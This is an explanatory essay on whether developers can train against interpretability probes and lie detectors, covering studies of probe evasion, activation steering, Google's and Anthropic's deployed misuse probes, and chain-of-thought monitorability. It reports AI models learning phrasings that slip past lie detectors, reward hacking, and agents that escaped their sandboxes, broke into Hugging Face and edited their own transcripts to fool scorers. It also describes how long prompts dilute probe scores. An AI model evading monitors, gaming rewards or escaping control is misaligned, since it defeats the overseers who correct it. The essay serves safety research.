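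They also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the student. When they sampled 32 candidate corrections and picked the one with the best probe score, the success rate was almost the same whether the probes read the student's activations or the frozen copy's. This is evidence that training against these probes left them usable, at least in the one training run tested. It is weaker evidence about the probe that flags hallucinations, because the reward never included that probe's score. On the trained model, the flagging system caught 56% of hallucinations, and 85% of its flags were correct.

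Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so a consistent mistake by Gemini could affect both, although the researchers audited samples by hand. Prasad and colleagues also accept that more optimization might eventually teach the student to evade the probes. McGrath said in the Cognitive Revolution interview that heavier training made the model incoherent before anyone saw it fool the probes. The experiment therefore cannot show what would happen if a model stayed coherent under that much training.

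This student also had little incentive to hallucinate. Its reward was no higher for a convincing falsehood than for a good correction, except where the probes or ratings made mistakes. In a product, human raters may prefer confident answers and fail to notice when those answers are wrong. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, suggested in the interview that such competing incentives might change the result, and McGrath agreed that the experiment would be worth running.

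### When lie detectors produce honesty and when they produce evasion

An earlier study included an incentive to deceive. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI system whether anything unusual has happened lately. The system's notes show that it recommended unsuitable content to children, but in the deceptive answer it denies any incident.

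The researchers imagined cheap human raters, who prefer a lie unless something alerts them, and expensive ones, who always recognise it. They fitted a linear probe to 5% of the data and used it to decide which answers the expensive raters would review. A truthful answer was worth 1, a lie the probe caught −1, and a lie it missed 2. They then trained versions of Llama, mostly the 8-billion-parameter one, on preferences generated from these values.

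The result depended heavily on the probe's recall and on the training method. With GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. With DPO, it learns from a fixed set of answer pairs that it did not write, so it has less chance to discover which answers the probe misses.

| Training method | Recall of the probe used in training | Answers that were lies after training |
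|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

The GRPO result at 57% is worse than the rewards alone would suggest. If the probe catches a share p of lies at random, lying earns 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p on average. Truth earns 1, so lying should earn more only when the probe catches less than a third of lies. Yet the trained model lied almost all the time, even though the probe had caught more than half of the lies in the dataset. Training had led the model to the kind of lie that this probe missed, rather than to a random sample of lies.

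Those lies got past the probe through their wording. The probe read only the original model's activations, as in Goodfire's design, so changes in the student's own activations could not have helped the lies pass. When Cundy and Gleave weakened the penalty for departing from the starting model's behaviour, the answers became formulaic. Nearly all opened with a tag announcing caution, followed by vague phrases about "initial reports". The probe scored these answers below its threshold.

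With a probe that caught about 68% of lies, a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model led to about 90% undetected lies, and increasing the penalty brought lying down towards zero. With a probe that caught about 91%, the penalty mattered much less. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend a probe that catches more than 90% of lies, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest starting model, methods that limit exploration, and a separate held-out detector.

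A company might struggle to meet these conditions. The same probe had a recall of 91% at a false positive rate of 1%, but only about 68% at 0.1%. A developer who cut false alarms tenfold would move from a setting that favoured honesty to one near the point where GRPO models began to lie. Cundy and Gleave add that recent training runs for reasoning models use increasingly weak penalties, and that a larger model may need fewer examples to find a gap in the detector. But probes also tend to become more accurate as models grow.

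At 57% recall, most of the trained model's lies scored below the threshold used in training but well above truthful answers, so a stricter threshold could have caught many of them. That would not have helped with the DPO model. Most of its answers were truthful, but their scores had risen too, so a stricter threshold would have flagged many of them.

One could object that the researchers invited this result by rewarding undetected lies directly. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), including Cundy and Gleave, tested a more natural case in *The Obfuscation Atlas*. They trained models on coding tasks where a program can pass by containing the answers the tests expect, and added a deception probe. Some models stayed honest, while others learned to evade the probe. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, McGrath concluded from the study that a poor probe puts much less pressure on a model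 to change its behaviour.

A probe that is accurate on ordinary outputs can still fail when used in training. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford student project, found that a linear probe could tell almost perfectly whether a small model had solved an arithmetic puzzle correctly, but the model's performance collapsed when the probe was added to the reward. Developers usually measure a probe's accuracy on texts the model writes before training, and training against the probe changes what the model writes.

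### Giving the model another way to fit the data

Nanda is most hopeful about methods that influence how a model generalises, or what broader lesson it learns from its examples. Gradient descent, the procedure that gradually adjusts the weights, tends to find the easiest way to improve the score. If the only way is to defeat a safeguard, the safeguard has to withstand everything training can produce. If the model could also fit the data in an acceptable way, the safeguard only has to be harder to defeat than the acceptable solution is to learn, which Nanda calls "a much lower bar".

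Goodfire has a research programme called intentional design, which is based on a similar idea. Goodfire aims to inspect what each piece of training data would teach a model and then choose which lessons to keep. McGrath's example is a set of texts in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Ordinary training on these texts improves the model's maths but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time.

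To separate these lessons, the researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many directions, most of which people can label with a concept. They calculate how closely the gradient in the residual stream lines up with each direction, weight the result by how active that direction is, and average over the text. This gives a rough list of the concepts the example would strengthen. For the pirate text, the list also included encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". McGrath imagines a language model reading such lists throughout training and using a written constitution to decide which changes to allow.

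McGrath says the obvious next step, subtracting the pirate directions from the gradient, fails. The training texts still reward pirate speech, and the model has many components that can produce it, so it learns to do so through other components, perhaps in a later layer. Goodfire calls this mistake "fighting backprop".

Inoculation prompting is an example of the approach McGrath prefers. For the pirate texts, it would mean instructing the model to talk like a pirate during training and removing the instruction afterwards. The instruction already accounts for the pirate speech, so training is less likely to build it into the weights. Goodfire describes its reward probe as another case of not fighting backprop, because the training only rewards better text. The essay says that algorithms for choosing among the lessons in a gradient exist, but doesn't describe them.

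*Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* asks whether choosing among parts of a gradient differs from penalising bad thoughts. One commenter compares the scheme to a design for a perpetual motion machine, because the general case against training on detectors implies that it has a flaw, even if the flaw is hard to find. The evidence from lie detectors doesn't support so absolute a claim, since training with the same kind of probe produced honest models in some cases and evasive ones in others.

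### Changing activations during training

Researchers can also influence what a model learns by altering its activations during training. This method does not add a detector score to the reward, and it differs from steering a deployed model because researchers stop altering the activations before release.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, removes an unwanted concept from the residual stream during training. If the unit vector u points in the direction of the concept, the method replaces each activation h with

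h′ = h − (u·h)u

In the earlier example, the direction towards falsehood was (3, −1). Removing it from the activation (3, 1) leaves (0.6, 1.8), which has no component in that direction. In practice, developers usually remove several directions at once, in both the forward and backward passes. The model then has to learn the task without relying on the concept.

Nanda, who worked on CAFT, says it "seems to somewhat work" and offers it as evidence for his point about generalisation. One of its main uses is against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as harmful medical advice, becomes malicious in general. The model can fit such data by learning only to give bad medical advice, so training does not have to undo the effect of the ablation.

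Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, object to tests of this kind because any method that simply limits generalisation will look good in them, even though developers usually want the desired lesson to generalise. They compared several methods on nine tasks where the data taught both a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as answering in French and emergent misalignment. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted one than inoculation prompting or preventative steering. However, the differences varied greatly between tasks, the confidence intervals were wide, and Riché and colleagues were promoting their own rival method.

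Preventative steering takes the opposite approach to ablation. To keep a model from becoming evil, the developer pushes it towards evil during training and stops when training ends. The developer does this with a persona vector, a steering vector for a character trait. Since the vector already supplies some of the trait, the weights should need to change less to fit the data.

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026), a study with two Goodfire authors, tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Ordinary training on extremely malicious answers raised the model's "evil" score to 91.7 out of 100, as judged by another model. Adding twice the persona vector at layer 20 during training kept the score to 33.3. On milder data, the score was 34.3 without the vector and 1.3 with it. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, so the effect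 depends on the vector's direction.

Preventative steering also interfered with harmless learning. When the malicious answers were all in capital letters, ordinary training taught the model to use capitals 99.4% of the time. With preventative steering at the same strength, it used them 50.8% of the time. Stronger steering blocked nearly all of the malice, but it also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

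Grant and colleagues also questioned the simple explanation that the method works because the vector accounts for the evil in the data. If that were the whole explanation, adding the vector should make the training text easier to predict, but at the strengths that protected the model, it could make prediction harder. They found that the vector often reversed the gradient along the evil direction, so training pushed the model away from the trait instead of towards it. Removing this part of the gradient weakened the protection but did not eliminate it, so something else must also contribute.

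These methods can leave hidden problems of their own. Riché and colleagues found that after inoculation prompting, prompts that shared keywords with the original instruction, or even told the model not to follow it, could bring the unwanted trait back. Such a model might pass ordinary tests but misbehave when a user happens to write a phrase that triggers the trait. Grant and colleagues found that with preventative steering, how strongly the trait appeared depended partly on whether the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) matched the one used in training.

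Developers may not need internal signals for this purpose. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that persona vectors and a penalty on changes in the model's outputs each reduced general misalignment by about 95%, though the penalty made unusual tasks harder to learn. The study concludes that the best current defence is to mix carefully chosen safety examples into the training data, although this led to more incoherent answers than the other two methods. A developer who wants to protect a held-out detector could use such data and leave the model's activations alone.

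### Safety aims and commercial interests

Nanda also guesses that using internals purely to improve a model's abilities, such as writing tidier code or adapting to a user's language, would do much less harm to auditing than using them to make the model safe. Training for abilities is unlikely to disturb how the model represents deception. Preventing reward hacking serves both purposes, and he thinks using internals for it might make deception in general harder to detect.

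Goodfire's leaders are similarly cautious about deception. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Balsam said he would not currently recommend using these techniques to make a model less deceptive, and acknowledged that it might never be a good idea. The company chose to work on hallucinations because it could measure them carefully and the stakes were low. McGrath said developers should not yet use the techniques to train frontier models, the most capable ones. He would first want evidence that people could still audit the model's internals at least as well as before.

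Goodfire nevertheless has a large financial interest in the answer. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) put its value at $1.25 billion, and Balsam said its contracts start in the seven figures. The company's web account of the hallucination experiment ends with an advertisement for Silico, a platform for "intentional model design". In *themanxloiner's shortform*, a LessWrong forum thread, one critic described Goodfire's whole value proposition as measuring misalignment, then training against the measurement. The critic supported research on the question but doubted that a company with these incentives, which had also asked employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, should do it.

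McGrath replied in the thread that the company's standard paperwork no longer included such agreements. He said leading AI companies were unlikely customers because there are few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and each could probably copy the technique. But he would not rule them out, because Goodfire might sell them monitoring tools or, eventually, a training method that had met a high standard of evidence. The critic thought one of these companies might buy Goodfire instead. Goodfire's funding announcement, *Our Series B*, invites partnerships with teams building "high-stakes or frontier systems", though the company also works on scientific models.

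Balsam argued that Goodfire has a business reason to be careful, because it also sells monitoring and would destroy part of its product if training made models unreadable. That incentive depends on customers being able to tell when monitoring has stopped working. The hallucination paper describes its method in enough detail for others to test it, but Goodfire has held back some of its other training techniques. McGrath gave commercial reasons for this, and also said that publishing everything at once would leave the company unable to pull back if a technique proved dangerous.

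## Why companies run detectors inside deployed models

A company can use probes to read a model's activations without training on what it finds. Google does this with Gemini, and Anthropic has built probes for Claude. Their main attraction is that they add almost nothing to the cost of a service. The usual alternative is a second language model that reads every conversation, which Kramár and colleagues note can double that cost if the second model is about as capable as the first.

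### Misuse by people and misconduct by models

Some detectors look for users who want help with something harmful, such as a cyberattack. These users have a reason to evade the detector, and they can keep rewording a request for as long as they keep their accounts. The model gains nothing from evading the detector, and users can influence its activations only through its input text. If someone finds wording that works, the company can add it to the detector's training data and retrain the detector without changing the model.

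Other detectors look for misconduct by the model itself, such as cheating on a task or taking an unauthorised action. The model may change in a way that defeats these detectors, usually because developers have trained it further. Some agents have also tried to hide their misconduct within a single run. But developers largely control the slower change that comes from training, since they decide whether the detectors' output influences it.

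Hostile users will try to evade a misuse detector as soon as it goes live, whatever the company does. A model may be under very little pressure to evade a misconduct detector until developers start acting on its alarms. Years of good results against hostile users therefore would not show how well the same kind of probe works when the model has been trained against it.

### Google's probes for Gemini

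Kramár and colleagues built probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Companies already train models to refuse such requests, but determined users can still get past that training. The requests are hard to detect because an attacker's prompt can look much like a security engineer's, and both somewhat resemble ordinary programming.

The biggest obstacle was prompt length. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, so a harmful request can sit inside a large amount of harmless code. The researchers made test prompts like this, averaging more than 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averages its scores across tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

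Averaging explains why detection collapses on long prompts. Suppose a probe gives each harmful token a score of 10 and every other token −1, and flags any prompt whose average is above 0. A harmful request of 50 tokens in a prompt of 200 gives an average of 1.75, so the probe flags it. The same request in a prompt of 900,000 tokens gives −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with nothing harmful in it, so the probe misses it.

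An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, which should let it ignore irrelevant ones. But the weights have to add up to one across the whole prompt, and hundreds of thousands of tokens with tiny weights can together outweigh a few dozen important ones. This probe missed 87.9% of long attacks.

Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids dilution but can cause false alarms, because a long prompt offers far more chances for a harmless passage to score highly by accident. If each token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so, a harmless 200-token prompt would set off a false alarm about once in 5,000 times, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. One of the researchers' probes of this type caught every long attack but also flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts.

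Their preferred design slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average inside each window, and reports the highest of these averages. This is a compromise: a single token with an unusually high score is less likely to trigger the detector, and a short harmful passage is no longer averaged away over the rest of the prompt. The researchers trained it only on short prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts gave a slightly lower overall error, 2.38% against 2.64%, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

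| Detector | Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | Harmless long prompts wrongly flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks disguised as stories missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Highest-score probe | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 38.14% |
| Sliding-window probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
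| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a reader | 0.7% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a reader | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error in the last column counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That suits a company whose users are nearly all harmless, but a probe can score 2.64% while missing two fifths of the attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence.

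The researchers got the best results by combining a probe with a language model in a cascade. The probe passes prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to the language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. A probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

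The size of the cascade's advantage is uncertain, because its error bars are wide and the researchers found the best settings by trying different thresholds on the test data. But the combination plausibly helps, since the two kinds of detector fail on different prompts. The sliding-window probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, while Flash missed 8.7%. Of the attacks disguised as stories, Flash missed half as many as the probe did.

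Google used these findings when it added misuse probes to the public versions of Gemini. The published probes run only on the user's input, and Kramár and colleagues list probes on the model's output as future work. The deployment is therefore evidence that activation monitoring is practical at scale, but not that it can catch a model misbehaving on its own initiative.

### Anthropic's two-stage screen for Claude

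Anthropic has concentrated on the narrower danger that Claude might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its first "Constitutional Classifiers" were separate language models that examined users' prompts and Claude's replies. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules about what Claude may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and caused Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

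Examining prompts and replies separately left a gap. A reply in coded language could look innocent to a classifier that had not seen the prompt where the user set up the code. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed it with an "exchange classifier" that reads each reply together with its prompt. This made the safeguard about 50% more expensive, so they looked for ways to avoid running it on everything. The final system works as follows:

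1. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude is writing.
2. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system then computes a final score, 0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score, and blocks the reply if the result is too high.

Anthropic tested this on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, in a "shadow" deployment, which records what a system would do without letting it act. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The probe can be this sensitive because more than 99% of the exchanges it escalates would still go through, without users noticing.

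Scoring a reply while the model is still writing it complicates the probe's training. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin with several harmless paragraphs. If every token counted equally, the probe would learn to give such openings high scores, even in conversations that stay harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's error by the exponential of its current score. A token that scores 4 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −2, so training concentrates on the passages that look harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange also gets a very large weight. This is appropriate because one alarm would cut off the reply.

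They also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that a single odd word can't get a conversation flagged. In testing, the probe did best when it read all of the model's layers, missing about 1.4% of a stored set of jailbreaks. It almost matched the Haiku-based classifier, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open Gemma models to illustrate how much less computation probes need than a separate classifier. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

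| System | Cost of the safeguard (older system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two language-model classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

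By these figures, refusals improved less than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic cites an 87% drop, from the 0.38% it reported for the original system to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues tested an updated version of that older design, it refused only 0.073%, and the cascade without a probe refused less than the one with it. Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, although the paper counts refusals across all traffic, some of which may have been harmful. The probe did clearly reduce computation. Anthropic puts the final overhead at about 1% of the computing needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

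The evidence on security is weaker than it appears from the table. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. At the oldest system's rate, that many attempts would have found between three and four serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. So chance could explain the apparent improvement, although no tester found a single technique that worked on all eight target questions.

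Anthropic says that probes are "harder to fool" because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal representations. Google's results do not support this as a general rule, since the sliding-window probe missed about twice as many of the disguised attacks as a language model that read the prompt. The two companies studied different subjects with different probes, so Anthropic may still be right about its own probes.

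Cunningham and colleagues have better evidence that the probe adds something new. On jailbreak attempts, its scores correlated less with the external classifier's scores than the scores of two external classifiers correlated with each other, even though all three were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's scores with the small classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two language-model classifiers, which takes more compute. A company that already has one text classifier may gain more from adding a probe than from adding a second text classifier.

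### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

There is less published evidence about detectors for a model's own misconduct. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026), Goodfire ran three capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for AI agents. It found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

Those rates seem extraordinarily high, which may be partly because Goodfire defines hacking broadly. Its examples are models that recognise they are in an evaluation, reason about hidden tests, or copy a solution from memory after being told to work it out. Copying clearly avoids the task, but a model could guess that hidden tests exist and still write an honest program. If such runs count as hacking, the figures overstate how often the models cheat.

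Goodfire looked for an internal signal by applying the difference-in-means method, which also produces steering vectors, to simple synthetic coding examples. A direction found this way might reflect something trivial about the examples, such as a word that appears only in the dishonest ones, so the researchers ran ordinary internet text through the model to see which passages activated the direction most strongly.

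One of the top passages was about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. Another described a system for turning aerial photographs into street maps, which cheated by using a barely visible signal to hide information it would need later. Neither passage resembles the synthetic code, so the direction probably represents a general idea of gaming a measure.

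Goodfire says that models "know" when they are reward hacking, but in the same check the direction was also strongly active when a model was only reading about someone else's cheating. A probe built on this signal might therefore flag an agent that is reviewing a colleague's code for shortcuts, or one that considers a cheat and rejects it. Developers would need to test the probe on plenty of honest work that involves thinking about cheating, much as Google tested its probes on harmless questions about security.

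Goodfire reports that its probes catch some reward hacking that a language model reading the chain of thought misses, and that the probes work on data quite unlike their training examples. It argues that probes would make it practical to monitor every run. Anthropic's recent investigation of its models' cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts. That is far too many for people to read, and having a second model read them would be expensive.

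A developer could use an alarm to pause a run before the agent does damage. Goodfire also suggests using the probes during training to find broken or impossible tasks that encourage cheating, and repairing them before training continues. This is one way an alarm can change a model even when the probe's score isn't part of the reward.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goodfire describes the break-in as reconnaissance by agents trying to work out how to cheat on the evaluation without getting caught.

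James Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) uses the incident to argue for reading models' internals. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations. These were all small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

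Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91 pages. METR also could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to it.

However, OpenAI says that a much simpler measure, its existing system for monitoring chains of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but that the system wasn't running. The incident is therefore stronger evidence for switching monitors on than for any particular kind of monitor.

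The altered transcripts give developers a reason to record some activations as events happen. A developer with a model's weights and an accurate transcript can recompute the activations later. But if an agent has edited the transcript, recomputing gives the activations for the edited text, which may omit the step investigators want to see. A recording made at the time avoids this problem, as long as the agent cannot access it too.

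Henry also acknowledges that the tools might not have worked. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that most existing techniques work poorly on large models doing long, complex tasks as agents, as these models were.

The incident seems to have increased commercial interest anyway. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer while staff tried to understand the breaches. The price in the headline is at least four times Goodfire's valuation at the start of the year.

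### Why written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

Reading a model's chain of thought has so far been an easier way for developers to find out what it is doing than running detectors inside it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 position paper with contributors from several AI companies, called this a unique opportunity for safety that might not last. *Monitoring Monitorability* later found that monitors that read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only a model's actions, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor. The leading models of the time were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

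Part of this advantage comes from how language models work. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much a model can work out before it has to write something. On a hard problem, it can get further by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back. As long as a harmful plan needs several such steps, some of it is likely to appear in the text. If a more capable model can carry out the same steps within its layers, it no longer has to write them down. This can happen even if nobody trained the model to hide anything.

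Recent models have moved in that direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI measured something different, how much a monitor learns from the reasoning a model does write, and found GPT-6 Astra's harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

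The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, has found the same trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI expected when it published a warning in May. Because this evidence comes from outside the companies, the decline is less likely to be a quirk of one developer's tests.

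Lindsey cites the decline as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its work. The team used to focus on a long-term project to break a model's computation down into understandable parts, but it now prioritises research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitors that read activations for misaligned thinking the model does not put into words. Lindsey wants to catch such behaviour in training as well as in deployment. The team also investigates incidents, where the important question is often what the model was "thinking" as it acted.

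Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers found an example of information that written reasoning can leave out, using a tool that translates activations into English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the tool, which is built from two copies of the model under study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which encourages the first copy to include useful information in its description.

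The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real use. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Running two full-sized copies of a model takes far more computation than calculating a probe's score, so the tool is better suited to investigations than to screening every conversation.

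None of this guarantees that detectors inside the model will be reliable replacements. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effects and limits as poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. It recommends judging the danger by an agent's access and the stakes of its task. A monitor can then trigger an automatic safeguard or human review.

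### What developers might do with the signals

As written reasoning becomes less informative, the information in activations becomes more valuable, and anything that might spoil it becomes a more serious risk. The 2025 position paper recommended that developers consider how each of their decisions would affect the chain of thought's usefulness to monitors. This recommendation is broader than the rule against training on detectors, because a new architecture or a change in ordinary training could make reasoning harder to read even if the reward doesn't involve a detector.

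The industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, is less protective of written reasoning. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends more research into monitorability but treats it as one consideration among several. The brief discusses process supervision, which means judging a model's reasoning steps as well as its final answer. This may require training on the chain of thought, and the brief accepts that it could be the right choice even if it makes the reasoning harder to monitor. A developer who did this would have more need of a detector that reads something other than the chain of thought.

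AISI's May report, *Loss of Oversight*, gives experts' views on a different response, training models to be easier to oversee. Most methods for this are at an early stage, but many experts thought that, with enough effort, such training could become a central part of oversight as models lose the need to reason in writing. They disagreed about whether its effects would last outside training, since a model might learn to look transparent only where it expects to be rewarded.

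Anthropic's plans for its misuse detectors also go beyond monitoring. Cunningham and colleagues suggest feeding the classifiers' signals directly into how a model chooses its next words, and training models to resist requests for disguised answers. The first change would let the detector influence a reply as the model writes it, instead of blocking a bad reply afterwards.

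## How a deployed detector can shape later models

A deployed model's weights stay fixed, so blocking a harmful reply that a probe flags protects people from that reply but doesn't change how the model behaves in later conversations. A detector can favour misbehaviour that it misses only if its flags affect the weights of a later model. For the probes now running on products like Gemini, that depends on what the company does with the flags when it develops the next version.

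### Routes from an alarm to the weights

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), companies update their models in separate phases. A company may collect feedback on a deployed model, fine-tune a new version, then evaluate and release it. A detector's alarms can enter this cycle at several points.

The most direct way a detector could shape a later model is if the company retrained the model on the conversations the detector flagged. There is no publicly known case of this with activation probes. Google and Anthropic have described how their probes flag conversations or pass them to a second classifier, but they have not described retraining Gemini or Claude on the results. The effect would depend largely on what the company taught the model about those conversations. *Should We Train Against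 (CoT) Monitors?* suggests asking a language model to describe the misbehaviour at several levels of generality, drawing a principle from the description, and training on that principle instead of penalising each flagged reply. A principle might also cover versions of the misbehaviour that the detector misses.

A developer could instead drop flagged examples from the training data. OpenAI does something like this in deliberative alignment, keeping only the example responses that follow its safety rules. Filtering penalises nothing, but it may not remove much of the misbehaviour. The same post describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who let a model learn to reward hack, removed the hacks from its transcripts and trained a second model on what was left. The second model still hacked and was misaligned. One possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up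 another model's traits from text that does not visibly express them.

Companies also choose between candidate versions of a model, and they could compare how often each one sets off a detector. Choosing a release by an activation probe's alarm rate is hypothetical too, but the incentive is easy to imagine. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers measure how monitorable their models' reasoning is, report the results as appropriate, and, all else equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". A company could fully follow the advice on training and still release whichever candidate's score looked best.

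A more common practice is to revise the training until the problem goes away. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic writes that alignment training for current products relies heavily on human iteration and review. Hubinger wants interpretability to become part of this process, both to watch for misalignment during training and to test fixes on models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned.

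The best-documented route is the accidental exposure of a model's reasoning to the system that scores it during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought in this way in about 8% of training episodes. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of its training. Anthropic had also exposed Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because it had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. OpenAI found that it had also exposed chains of thought to its graders during training.

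These accidents show that a company can intend to keep a signal out of training and fail for several models in a row. They involved written reasoning, so they are not evidence that any company has trained on a probe by mistake. Training can also affect a signal that no grader reads. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too.

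### Discarding the versions that set off the alarm

Suppose a company does choose between versions by their alarms. The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. The company trains 1,000 variants of a model, and a share p = 10% of them misbehave. Its detector has a recall of r = 90%, meaning in this case that it flags 90% of the misbehaving variants, and a false positive rate of f = 1%. The company discards every variant that the detector flags. Among those that remain, the share that misbehaves is

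p′ = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Of the 100 misbehaving variants, 10 survive, along with 891 of the 900 good ones. That makes p′ = 10/901, or about 1.1%.

The company is better off, since a variant picked at random is now nine times less likely to misbehave. The screening has not created any hidden misbehaviour, because the ten variants that escaped the detector would have misbehaved anyway, and their share of the total has risen only from 1% to 1.1%. But the detector has already missed all the misbehaving variants that remain.

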